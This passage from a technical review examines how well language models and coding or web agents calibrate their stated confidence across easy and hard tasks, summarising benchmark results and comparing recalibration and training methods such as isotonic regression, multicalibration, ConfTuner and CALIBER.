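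For OLMo2-13B, text about the question had more influence than generic confidence language in about 44% of comparisons. For the smaller OLMo2-7B, it had more influence in about 59%. The two models come from the same family but gave opposite results, and Xia and colleagues warn that individual influence estimates are noisy. Their search could also miss relevant texts with different wording. The study makes the habit plausible for one model, but it doesn't test whether that habit causes a low β.

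### Training that rewards confident answers or guessing

After a model learns to predict text, developers train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. If people prefer confident answers, this training could directly reward high confidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* raises this possibility but doesn't test it.

Miao and Ungar offer some indirect evidence. Before they intervened, the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B stated a mean confidence of about 88%. Without instruction tuning, Qwen stated 60–67% and Llama 45–52%, depending on the question set. Instruction tuning evidently raised confidence. Some of the increase may be justified, since instruction-tuned models often answer better. Higher confidence isn't the same as a lower β, but it leaves less room for confidence to rise on easier tasks. *When Linguistic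 and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* found that worded confidence tended to agree better with token probabilities as models without instruction tuning got larger. With instruction tuning, agreement levelled off or fell.

Another mechanism is grading that rewards guessing. If a right answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, a model does best by always answering. The score doesn't depend on stated confidence, however, so the model has no reason to call a guess "almost certain" rather than "unsure". This kind of grading can explain why models attempt tasks they will fail, but it can explain their high confidence only if they also learn to associate answering with sounding sure.

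Wang and colleagues came close to testing this when they trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for correct answers only. Its average ECE fell from 0.344 to 0.315 on mathematics benchmarks, where accuracy rose, and rose from 0.469 to 0.515 on general reasoning, where accuracy fell slightly. Most of the error was therefore present before this training. The starting model had already been through earlier rounds of training, and the comparison doesn't rule those out as a cause.

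Training can also preserve a habit that it penalizes. In reinforcement learning, a model learns only from the responses it produces. Wang and colleagues show that the push towards or away from a confidence value i is

πᵢ(uᵢ − J),

where πᵢ is the probability that the model states the value, uᵢ is its expected reward and J is the average reward. If the model states 0.30 once in a thousand responses, the push towards 0.30 is at most a thousandth of the range of possible rewards, even when 0.30 is exactly right. After training with a penalty for miscalibration, the model's confidence still changed only about a quarter as much as its success rate between two mathematics benchmarks.

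Wang and colleagues then broke the habit before reinforcement learning by fine-tuning the model on responses with confidence values spread evenly over the scale. With one reinforcement learning method, this raised the correlation between mean confidence and accuracy across eight mathematics benchmarks from 0.77 to 0.96. This is the most direct evidence that habit contributes to the problem, because changing the habit changed the model's responses. But the new confidence values were partly based on the model's success rate on each question, so the fine-tuning also taught it which questions it usually gets wrong.

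## What has been measured from easy tasks to hard ones

Few studies have measured stated confidence at several levels of difficulty, and most of them asked for numbers. Two of the results described earlier used verbal labels. With labels alone, the three reasoning models tested by Yoon and colleagues had a higher ECE on NonambigQA than on TriviaQA, where they answered more questions correctly. The five chat models tested by Tian and colleagues had a higher ECE on TruthfulQA than on TriviaQA when the labels were scored with survey values.

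All the studies below used confidence expressed as numbers. The size of the calibration errors may be different for verbal labels, which usually had a lower ECE than numbers from the same model.

### LifeEval: difficulty set in the prompt

LifeEval, a test introduced in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, changes how hard a question is without changing its subject. The prompt gives a person's sex and current age. The model guesses the age at which the person will die and states, as a number from 0 to 1, its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculate the actual chance from official US life tables. That chance is very high for a guess within 20 years about an 80-year-old man and low for a guess within one year about a 25-year-old.

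This design avoids the artefacts that come from sorting tasks by success, and the life tables supply a probability instead of a single lucky or unlucky outcome. Averaged over 11 models, the results at the two ends were:

| Range allowed | Mean confidence | Success rate | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% | +0.246 |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% | −0.115 |

A line through both averages, which the paper doesn't fit itself, has a slope of 46.3/82.4, or about 0.56, and a crossing point near 66%. Confidence changed a little more than half as much as success, compared with less than a fifth as much in the worked example.

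Models differ widely around the average. For each model, the researchers regressed the signed gap on difficulty, defined as 1 minus the best success rate any guess could achieve. A coefficient of 0 means the gap is the same at every difficulty. The models' success rates were 48% to 55%, close to the maximum possible 56.8%, so the coefficient is roughly 1 minus the slope β. A coefficient near 1 therefore means confidence hardly changes with difficulty.

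Models that can recall the life tables have an advantage because they can calculate their chance of being right. Another model therefore checked each response for signs of recalled table values. The last column gives the coefficient for responses without such signs, with the number of those responses in parentheses.

| Model | Type | Mean confidence | ECE | Coefficient | Strong signs of recall | Coefficient without signs of recall |
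|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 57.2% | 0.031 | 0.053 | 71.5% | 0.053 (45) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 53.4% | 0.025 | 0.092 | 71.0% | 0.080 (35) |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Reasoning | 53.1% | 0.040 | 0.180 | 0.1% | 0.177 (692) |
| GPT-o3 | Reasoning | 54.1% | 0.029 | 0.189 | 50.1% | 0.412 (36) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 49.8% | 0.063 | 0.327 | 0.3% | 0.264 (483) |
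| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chat | 63.6% | 0.098 | 0.192 | 34.9% | 0.238 (261) |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 59.8% | 0.085 | 0.604 | 0% | 0.598 (706) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 63.7% | 0.124 | 0.782 | 0.7% | 0.768 (709) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Chat | 72.0% | 0.185 | 0.874 | 7.5% | 0.875 (238) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chat | 59.9% | 0.142 | 0.941 | 9.9% | 0.896 (252) |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 79.8% | 0.267 | 0.996 | 0% | 0.990 (731) |

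The average coefficient was 0.168 for the reasoning models and 0.732 for the chat models. Stated confidence correlated with the actual chance of being right at 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. The division isn't perfect, since Gemini 2.5 Flash, classed here as a chat model, responded to difficulty about as well as Claude Sonnet 3.7.

Recall can't explain all of the reasoning models' advantage. Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed almost no sign of recall and had a coefficient of 0.177 on 692 clean responses, while GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Haiku 3 had coefficients of 0.60 to 0.99 on similar numbers of clean responses. The two reasoning models with the lowest coefficients had too few clean responses to tell whether recall explains their advantage.

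Claude Haiku 3 barely changed its confidence. If it stated its average of about 80% at every range and succeeded as often as the other models, it would be overconfident by 70 points at one year and underconfident by 12 points at twenty years. The pooled ECE doesn't always reveal this kind of failure. GPT-4o's pooled ECE was 0.085, not far above Claude Sonnet 4's 0.063, but GPT-4o's coefficient was almost twice as high. GPT-4o's average confidence happened to be close to its average success rate.

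LifeEval is also unusually favourable to models in one respect, because they can judge the difficulty of a question without knowing anything about their own ability. The chance of guessing a lifespan to within a year is low for everyone. A coding agent predicting whether its fix will work also has to know how good it is at fixing bugs.

### Question sets that some models find easy

The same study included four ordinary question sets: science questions (SciQ), reading comprehension from the SAT (SAT-EN), true-or-false trivia (BoolQ) and logic puzzles from the law school admission test (LSAT-AR). Averaging the published results for the 11 models gives:

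| Question set | Success rate | Mean confidence | Signed gap | Range of ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 96% | 91% | −0.05 | 0.03–0.15 |
| SAT-EN | 94% | 82% | −0.12 | 0.07–0.24 |
| BoolQ | 82% | 92% | +0.10 | 0.04–0.17 |
| LSAT-AR | 59% | 84% | +0.25 | 0.01–0.57 |

On average, the models were slightly more confident on the logic puzzles than on the reading questions, although their success rate on the puzzles was about 36 points lower. The crossing point is between 82% and 94%, well above the 66% in LifeEval, so it isn't a fixed property of these models.

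ECE can be high even on easy questions. On SAT-EN, 10 of the 11 models were underconfident, by 6 to 22 percentage points. GPT-o3 answered 98% of the questions correctly with a mean confidence of 76%. Its ECE of 0.22 was higher than on any other set, including the logic puzzles.

Some of this underconfidence may come from the prompt. On SciQ, SAT-EN and LSAT-AR, the models had to assign every answer option a probability, totaling 1, so any probability they gave to a wrong option reduced their confidence in the right one. On BoolQ, the models gave a single number, and ten of the 11 were overconfident. The format can't be the only cause, because LSAT-AR used the same format as SAT-EN and produced the largest overconfidence.

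LSAT-AR had the lowest average success rate but also the lowest ECE of any model on any of the four sets, 0.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The set wasn't hard for that model, which got 97% of the puzzles right. The 11 models fall into two distinct groups:

| Models | Success rate | Mean confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, GPT-o3, DeepSeek-R1 | 96% | 94% | 0.01–0.15 |
| The other seven | 37% | 78% | 0.32–0.57 |

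The groups differ by 59 percentage points in success but only 16 in confidence. The stronger models have a lower ECE mainly because they solve more puzzles, not because the weaker models express more confidence. For example, GPT-o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 had almost the same mean confidence (82% and 81%), but GPT-o3 solved 97% of the puzzles and was underconfident (ECE 0.15), while Claude Sonnet 3.7 solved 42% and was overconfident (ECE 0.39).

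The LSAT-AR results cover only 86 of the original 230 questions, because the researchers kept a question only if every model gave a usable answer. Across the study, they also dropped 54 replies in which a model hedged with phrases such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because they had no rule for scoring them. Models may hedge most on hard questions, so dropping these replies could raise average confidence there, although 54 is too few to matter much overall.

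### A harder benchmark and a weaker model

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compares the same model on tasks of different difficulty, as in LifeEval, and different models on the same tasks, as on LSAT-AR. It tests agents that work through a computer's command line. The models are GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open-weight models, and two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, a version of Qwen3.5-9B trained further on command-line tasks.

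Each model read the task description and stated its probability of success before taking any action. The researchers also had each model attempt every task 32 times, which gives a much more precise success rate than a single run. They used two benchmarks, TBLite with 100 tasks and the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1 with 89. The predicted rates below are the success rates plus the published gaps, and the slopes follow from them:

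| Model | TBLite: success | TBLite: predicted | Terminal-Bench: success | Terminal-Bench: predicted | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | 62% | 77% | 0.8 |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | 32% | 56% | 0.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | 22% | 63% | 0.9 |

All three models predicted much less success on the harder benchmark, which is good evidence that models can tell hard tasks from easy ones. Their overconfidence grew by only 2 or 3 points. With about 100 tasks in each benchmark, a change that small could easily be chance, so confidence may have fallen as much as success did. Sorting can't have produced the result, because the tasks were divided into two benchmarks before any of these models attempted them.

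The models did much worse at judging their own ability. On TBLite, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded 31 points less often than GLM-5.2 but predicted only 6 points less success, a slope of 0.19 between models. On Terminal-Bench, the slope was 0.36. On one task involving authentication for a web connection, both models predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

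A model can respond well to difficulty and still be badly calibrated. Qwen3.5-9B's predictions fall steeply as tasks get harder, but they are about 40 points too high on both benchmarks. Measuring only how the gap between predicted and actual success changes with difficulty would miss most of this error.

Tmax-9B, a further-trained version of Qwen3.5-9B, had a smaller gap between predicted and actual success than the original model. On TBLite, the gap was 38 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 22 for Tmax-9B. Tmax-9B's success rate was 13 points higher and its predicted success was 3 points lower, so about four fifths of the improvement came from higher success. On Terminal-Bench, its gap was 17 points smaller, with about 10 points from higher success and 7 from lower predictions.

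Suvarna and colleagues report Brier scores on TBLite of 0.21 for GLM-5.2 and 0.30 to 0.40 for the two small models. All three would have scored better if they had always stated their own success rate as their confidence. GLM-5.2 would have improved only slightly, to 0.20, and the small models to 0.25 or less.

### Coding agents on hard tasks

The agents that predicted 77% success and achieved 22% come from a study that covers only the hard end of the scale. Kaddour and colleagues drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repairs that change an average of 107 lines across four files. A separate agent, built on the same model as the one doing the repair, estimated the chance of success on a scale from 0 to 100. It could read the code but not run it. The researchers collected estimates before the repair, in a standard review afterwards, and in a review that told the agent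 to look for bugs. Each cell gives the signed gap, then the ECE:

| Model | Success rate | Before the repair | Standard review | Bug-finding review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | +0.35, 0.35 | +0.39, 0.42 | +0.26, 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | +0.77, 0.77 | +0.55, 0.66 | +0.40, 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | +0.37, 0.38 | +0.34, 0.37 | +0.20, 0.24 |

Gemini's estimates averaged 99% before the repair, so its ECE of 0.77 nearly equals its failure rate. The same is true of any agent that is always nearly certain, whatever the tasks.

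These results show how overconfident the agents were on this benchmark, but not how their stated confidence changes with difficulty. An agent that stated 95% confidence on easy repairs and 77% on these would produce the same figures as one that stated 77% on everything.

A smaller test with 25 tasks suggests that reviewers can recognize better work. GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, and Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. GPT succeeded more often on the full set of tasks, which would explain both results more simply than Kaddour and colleagues' account of self-preference in GPT and the opposite in Gemini. Both reviewers still overestimated both models' chances of success.

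Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested a wider range of models on easier programming tasks. Models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated, as a percentage, their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks. The prompt warned that a later failure would be a very costly mistake. The researchers switched off extended reasoning because a model could otherwise have solved the task before giving its estimate. Every model was overconfident, though most did better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't. Overconfidence fell steadily from the weaker Claude models to the stronger ones, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

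In a second experiment, models received nine programming contracts in a row. A correct solution earned a dollar and a wrong one cost a dollar, and models could decline any contract. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model would succeed on half of them. After eight contracts, when they could see the results of those they had accepted, all the models still predicted success more than half the time. Several Claude models and GPT-4.5 became less overconfident, though, and earned more as a result, mainly by declining more contracts.

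The size of the gap in this experiment depends partly on how the researchers chose the tasks. Half were tasks that every model had solved, and half were tasks that every model had failed. A model that normally solves 60% of such tasks, and reports 60% confidence, would look 10 points overconfident on this mixture before it had any feedback. The lack of adjustment after feedback is stronger evidence, because by then a model could learn from its own failures.

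### Confidence during a run

An agent learns more about a task as it works, which could correct an estimate that was too high at the start. The evidence on this is mixed. Kaddour and colleagues had their reviewing agents estimate success after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps in each run:

| Model | Success rate | Mean estimate at 25%, 50%, 75% | ECE at 25%, 50%, 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67%, 63%, 47% | 0.32, 0.32, 0.19 |
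| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87%, 80%, 67% | 0.65, 0.58, 0.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58%, 37%, 17% | 0.31, 0.19, 0.21 |

The success rates are fixed here, so ECE could fall only if the estimates changed. GPT and Claude improved on ECE without getting better at telling which runs would succeed. Estimates fell by similar amounts whether the run went on to succeed or fail, and GPT's AUROC was 0.53 at both the first and last checkpoints. Claude's AUROC dropped from 0.62 to 0.52, and Claude had become underconfident by the last checkpoint. Only Gemini's AUROC improved, from 0.49 to 0.64.

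Barkan and colleagues found the opposite trend in Claude models. In their third experiment, ten models worked on SWE-bench Verified, another set of software repair tasks, and estimated their chance of success after every tool call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. Models with extended reasoning did no better than the others, unlike in LifeEval.

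In the experiment by Barkan and colleagues, the working agent assessed its own progress. Kaddour and colleagues instead gave a separate agent a partial record of the run and told it to look for signs of confusion, which may have lowered its estimates. The two experiments also used different models and benchmarks, so it isn't possible to isolate the cause of the difference in results.

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on web research tasks, which can take dozens of steps. The tasks were searches for hard-to-find facts, in English and Chinese, and expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The models reported a confidence from 0 to 100 at each step.

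| Point in the run | Mean confidence | Success rate | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 77.05% | 30.77% | 0.463 |
| End | 64.99% | 30.77% | 0.342 |

At both points, ECE equals the signed gap to three decimals, so the models were overconfident at nearly every level of confidence. The 0.12 fall in ECE came entirely from lower confidence. It is a poor measure of how much more useful the confidence numbers became, since average AUROC rose from at most 0.60 halfway through to 0.85 at the end. Flagging runs with a final confidence below 90% would have caught 76% of the failed runs, and 88% of the flagged runs would have been failures.

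These ECE figures have a serious weakness because the main prompt asked how likely the current step was to retrieve useful information, not how likely the final answer was to be right. An agent could correctly expect a search to be useful and still fail at the task. Li and colleagues also tried two prompts about the final answer. With one model, both produced the same late rise in AUROC, which supports the finding on discrimination but doesn't show what the ECE would have been.

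The same problem affects the GPT-5.1 results in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026). The agent shopped online, did household tasks in a text simulation and used copies of real websites. Two further versions of these benchmarks left out necessary details from half of the tasks. Across the five benchmarks and three ways of prompting, the ECE of the last reported confidence ranged from 0.24 to 0.66. But the agent was rating, from 0 to 1, its confidence that the chosen action would bring it closer to its goal, which could be high even when its confidence in completing the whole task was low.

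Matsnev also checked what a low ECE means when agents usually fail. He replaced the confidence for each run with 1 divided by the number of steps in that run, a score that uses nothing the agent reported. On the shopping benchmark, this score had an ECE of 0.16, 0.21 and 0.32 for the three ways of prompting. Two of these are lower than every ECE for the agent's actual last-step confidence. The score does well largely because it is usually small and the agents usually fail.

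### Results affected by how runs were sorted

LifeEval and the two terminal benchmarks set task difficulty independently of the runs they scored. Some other published comparisons sorted runs by outcome or something closely related to it, so they need more careful interpretation.

Kaddour and colleagues report that 62% of estimates for failed repairs were 70% or higher, while only 11% of estimates for successful repairs were below 30%. They conclude that overconfidence is much more common than underconfidence. The percentages alone don't prove this, because the estimates were sorted by outcome, but the first percentage is too high for the estimates to be calibrated. The average success rate of the three models was 28%. If their estimates were calibrated, at most 40% of them could be 70% or higher, since 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.28 would already account for every success. At most 30% of the repairs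 with those estimates would fail, which is 12% of all repairs and 17% of the failures. The observed 62% is far higher, so the agents were clearly overconfident.

The web research results may reflect a different selection effect. The success rate of 30.77% is lower than the average for any of the three benchmarks, which ranged from 32% to 50%, probably because Li and colleagues compared stages only for runs with at least 11 steps. Agents tend to take longer when they are struggling, so this probably excluded many successful runs. If so, the gap between confidence and success rate would be smaller across all runs. Even with a success rate of 50%, it would still be 27 points at the halfway stage if confidence stayed the same.

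Li and colleagues also sorted one model's English search tasks into hard, medium and easy by how many of eight runs succeeded, then analysed those same runs. A signed gap for each group would include the sorting error described earlier, but they report AUROC instead. Five steps after the agent last changed its search strategy, AUROC was 0.74 on hard tasks, 0.82 on medium ones and 0.77 on easy ones. So the agent's confidence distinguished successful runs from failed ones about as well on hard tasks, where it succeeded 5% of the time, as on easy ones, where it succeeded 91% of the time.

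## Correcting the labels, and whether the correction survives harder tasks

If the claims a model labels "almost certain" are true only 74% of the time, an evaluator can either refit the probability attached to each label, leaving the model unchanged, or train the model to choose its labels better. Either method can bring the ECE close to zero on tasks like those used for the correction, but much of the improvement can disappear on harder tasks.

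### Refitted values depend on the mix of tasks

The simplest correction replaces each label's stated confidence with its success rate on a set of graded tasks. Isotonic regression also fits values to these success rates, but ensures that a higher-confidence label never gets a lower value than a lower-confidence one. Platt scaling replaces a stated confidence p with σ(ap + b), where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 and the evaluator fits a and b to the results. It has only two parameters, which helps when some labels are rare.

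All three methods look only at the label, so two answers with the same label always get the same probability. That probability is an average over whatever tasks were in the fitting set. Let π be the share of easy tasks in that set, u how often the model uses the label on each kind of task, and a the label's success rate there. The fitted value is

(π u_easy a_easy + (1 − π) u_hard a_hard) / (π u_easy + (1 − π) u_hard).

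For "almost certain" in the worked example, an even mix gives (0.5 × 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.50 × 0.40)/0.65, or 0.738. Other mixes give other values for the same model:

| Easy tasks in the fitting set | Almost certain | Likely | Unsure | ECE on easy tasks | ECE on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.470 |
| 90% | 0.914 | 0.672 | 0.393 | 0.045 | 0.407 |
| 50% | 0.738 | 0.457 | 0.250 | 0.226 | 0.226 |
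| 10% | 0.483 | 0.325 | 0.207 | 0.453 | 0.050 |
| 0% | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.524 | 0 |

The pooled ECE on the fitting set is zero in every row. The values fitted on easy tasks alone equal the convention mapping, so an evaluator who tested only easy tasks would conclude that the labels needed no correction. Adding a few hard tasks to the fitting set barely helps, since the ECE on hard tasks is still 0.407 when one task in ten is hard.

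Refitting also leaves the model's words unchanged. In *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur (2024) changed the words themselves. They asked Gemini 1.0 models whether their own answers were true, used the probability of "true" as a confidence score, and corrected the scores with isotonic regression on 1,000 or 2,000 graded questions. They then used the survey of 123 readers to match each corrected score to a phrase, and trained the models to write that phrase after the answer. With this method, the model in the worked example would replace "almost certain" with "likely", "likely" with "about even", and "unsure" with "unlikely".

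The trained Gemini models were well calibrated on new questions from the two datasets used in training, but Chaudhry and colleagues didn't test them on harder ones. They had also planned to use TruthfulQA, but left it out because isotonic regression on 100 of its questions didn't correct the scores well enough.

### Moving fitted values to another dataset

*Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* tested whether values fitted on one dataset transfer to others. Seven models answered questions from seven datasets, including school mathematics, medicine and law, and expressed their confidence in phrases of their own choosing. Each phrase's value was the share of answers given with it that were correct on one dataset's training questions. For example, GPT-4o used "fairly certain" 31 times on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning, and was right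 20 times, for a value of 0.645. With so few uses, the 95% interval runs from about 0.48 to 0.81. The study then scored the values on test questions from the same dataset and from the other datasets, and compared both results with the models' numerical confidence.

| Model | ECE: phrases, same dataset | ECE: phrases, other datasets | ECE: numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.101 | 0.160 | 0.227 |
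| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.079 | 0.236 | 0.218 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.077 | 0.204 | 0.180 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.048 | 0.104 | 0.089 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.106 | 0.248 | 0.245 |
| GPT-4o | 0.086 | 0.118 | 0.076 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.077 | 0.172 | 0.128 |
| Average | 0.082 | 0.177 | 0.166 |

Applying the fitted values to another dataset more than doubled the average error and eliminated their advantage over numbers, which needed no fitting. This is probably because, as in the worked example, a phrase's value rose and fell with the model's overall accuracy on the dataset (average correlation 0.76). Values fitted on a dataset where the model is more accurate will therefore tend to be too high on one where it is less accurate. The published averages include moves to both easier and harder datasets, so they don't show how large the error is when the new dataset is harder.

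The order of the phrases by success rate also transferred poorly. The average rank correlation between datasets was 0.21, and it was still 0.21 among phrases used at least 100 times, so rare phrases can't explain it. Answers a model labels "pretty sure" might be right more often than those it labels "likely" in one subject, and less often in another. If so, refitting on the first subject can make the labels worse at ranking answers in the second. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* found a fairly stable phrase order, but it compared the phrases with the models' internal confidence instead of their success rate.

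### Adding information about the task

A refit can separate easy from hard tasks only if it uses information besides the label. In the worked example, an evaluator who knows which half each task comes from can fit a value for each label in each half, giving six values instead of three. The ECE then falls to zero in both halves, and the Brier score falls from 0.205 to 0.147.

Multicalibration extends this to many overlapping groups. A typical algorithm searches for a group and a confidence level where the success rate differs from the stated confidence by more than a set tolerance. It adjusts the probabilities for those cases and repeats the search until it finds none. Someone has to list the groups beforehand, and each group needs enough graded tasks. The method doesn't guarantee calibration on a new kind of hard task that isn't on the list.

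The correction also requires a way to tell whether a new task belongs to the easy or hard half. Suppose a classifier assigns three in four tasks to the correct half, and its mistakes are unrelated to the label or the outcome. Fitting one value for each combination of label and assigned half would then reduce the ECE on hard tasks from 0.226 to only 0.173.

When the user knows that the tasks come from a new group but has few results from it, few-shot recalibration can estimate a correction from a handful of examples. With 20 graded hard tasks from the worked example, refitting all three labels would leave an average ECE of about 0.14 on further hard tasks, because "unsure" would appear only about four times. Lowering all three convention values by the average overconfidence on the 20 tasks would leave about 0.11. Both are much lower than 0.470. For the engineer with the bug, 20 past repairs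 of the same kind could be more useful than thousands of graded trivia answers.

An auxiliary model can supply information about the task automatically. Xia, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2025), in *Influences on LLM Calibration*, trained BERT, a small language model, to read a question with a larger model's answer and predict whether the answer is right. One version learns from the answers of a single model, while another reads answers from several models and can use disagreement between them as a sign of possible error. The study covered 12 models, four prompt styles and four sets of factual questions.

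Across settings with accuracies from roughly 20% to 70%, the ECE of the auxiliary models stayed fairly stable, while that of the models' own stated probabilities rose as accuracy fell. These results are for Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, with a prompt that asked for a probability:

| Model | ECE: stated | ECE: auxiliary | AUROC: stated | AUROC: auxiliary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-27B | 0.512 | 0.038 | 0.685 | 0.597 |
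| Llama3-70B | 0.406 | 0.079 | 0.698 | 0.625 |
| Llama3.1-70B | 0.435 | 0.041 | 0.711 | 0.660 |
| Qwen2-72B | 0.433 | 0.051 | 0.734 | 0.595 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.472 | 0.031 | 0.655 | 0.580 |

The auxiliary model here is the single-model version that Xia and colleagues rate best overall. Its ECE is about five to fifteen times lower than that of the larger model's stated confidence, but its AUROC is also lower. In these settings, it learned roughly how often the larger model succeeds but was worse than the stated confidence at picking out wrong answers. Someone who needs both low ECE and high AUROC could refit the stated confidence using the auxiliary model's output as a second input.

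The training and test questions came from the same four datasets, so the auxiliary models were trained on graded answers from each dataset, including the hard datasets. The stable ECE therefore doesn't show that the correction transfers to harder tasks. The comparison with Platt scaling is also weaker than it looks, because something probably went wrong with the fit. After scaling, the token probabilities in this setting still had an ECE of 0.25 to 0.36, but a curve fitted to similar questions should at least match the average success rate.

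### Training with a proper scoring rule

The other remedy is to change the confidence the model states, for example by training it with a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, as the loss. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does this without any estimate of the correct confidence.

The model first answers a question and starts to write its confidence as a percentage. At that point it assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the method reads off the probabilities q₀ to q₁₀₀ of the numbers 0 to 100, rescaled to add up to 1. A grader marks the answer as right (y = 1) or wrong (y = 0). The loss is the squared error of each number, weighted by how likely the model was to state it:

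loss = Σ qᵢ (y − i/100)², summed over i = 0, …, 100.

After each question, training adjusts the model's parameters to lower this loss. After a wrong answer, the adjustment moves probability from high confidence numbers to low ones, and after a right answer it does the reverse.

To see where this leads, suppose the model's chance of being right is η. The expected squared error of stating i/100 is

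(η − i/100)² + η(1 − η).

The second term is the same for every number, so the best number is the one nearest to η. The loss is a weighted average of these errors, so it is smallest when the model puts all its probability on that number.

The same loss works for labels once each has a numerical value. In the worked example, the model has a 0.40 chance of success on the hard tasks it labels "almost certain". Under the convention mapping, the expected loss on these tasks is 0.54 for "almost certain", 0.36 for "likely" and 0.25 for "unsure", so training would push the model towards "unsure". On the easy tasks, every label already has the right value, so the loss would not push the model to change its labels. Training on easy tasks alone would therefore leave the expected calibration error of 0.470 on hard tasks largely unchanged.

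Li and colleagues trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and tested them on that set and four others. Each cell gives the ECE before and after training:

| Test set | LLaMA | Qwen | Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (used in training) | 0.480 → 0.041 | 0.631 → 0.421 | 0.677 → 0.103 |
| GSM8K | 0.190 → 0.128 | 0.131 → 0.130 | 0.293 → 0.213 |
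| TriviaQA | 0.190 → 0.039 | 0.430 → 0.355 | 0.372 → 0.174 |
| StrategyQA | 0.147 → 0.139 | 0.220 → 0.182 | 0.281 → 0.182 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.377 → 0.196 | 0.479 → 0.348 | 0.575 → 0.272 |

The ECE fell in all 15 comparisons, though sometimes only slightly. Qwen's ECE of 0.421 on HotpotQA shows that the mathematical guarantee applies to the minimum of the loss, which training may not reach.

These results provide little evidence about harder tasks. HotpotQA, the training set, had the highest ECE before training for all three models. If the error was overconfidence, Ministral answered at most about a third of the HotpotQA questions correctly. HotpotQA was probably one of the hardest of the five datasets, so the models were mostly tested on easier questions than those they trained on. They also learned to state numbers rather than labels. When Li and colleagues asked them for "high", "medium"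 or "low" instead, AUROC was better than with other training methods, but they did not report ECE for these labels because the labels had no defined probabilities.

### Training tested where the model mostly fails

*CALIBER* is a much harder test. It uses reinforcement learning to train a model to state its confidence as a number before it reasons and again after it answers. The reward for the first number is highest when it matches the model's success rate over several attempts at the question. The reward for the second depends on whether that answer was right. Training used 30,000 mathematics problems that a small Llama model solved at most 70% of the time. The results below are for the second number and a model with 7 billion parameters. The "single number" method trains only the confidence stated after the answer, and "swapped" trains the first number on whether the answer was right and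 the second on the success rate.

| Test set | Success rate | ECE: before training | ECE: single number | ECE: swapped | ECE: *CALIBER* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, as in training | 78% | 0.208 | 0.092 | 0.024 | 0.028 |
| TriviaQA | 63% | 0.276 | 0.161 | 0.128 | 0.082 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 38% | 0.419 | 0.149 | 0.123 | 0.093 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 5% | 0.720 | 0.546 | 0.529 | 0.296 |

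The method was tested on tasks that were harder, as measured by success rate, than those it was trained on, and much of the correction survived. If the error on SimpleQA is all overconfidence, mean confidence there fell from 77% to about 35%. The slope β of mean confidence against success rate, measured between mathematics and SimpleQA, rose from about 0.3 to about 0.6. Confidence of 35% is still far too high for a model that is right 5% of the time. Its Brier score on SimpleQA was 0.163, while a constant forecast of 5% would have scored 0.048.

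Results on the training subject did not reliably predict results on other subjects. The swapped version was slightly better on mathematics but had almost twice the error on SimpleQA. With a larger, 30-billion-parameter model, a method that trained only the number stated before reasoning had an ECE of 0.023 on mathematics, which was nearly the best. Its AUROC was 0.508, which means it had learned to state almost the same number every time, and its ECE on SimpleQA was 0.756.

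Success rate explains only part of the difference in ECE between test sets, because they also differ in subject and format. The larger model trained with *CALIBER* got 58% of GPQA and 57% of TriviaQA right, but its ECE was 0.025 on GPQA and 0.111 on TriviaQA.

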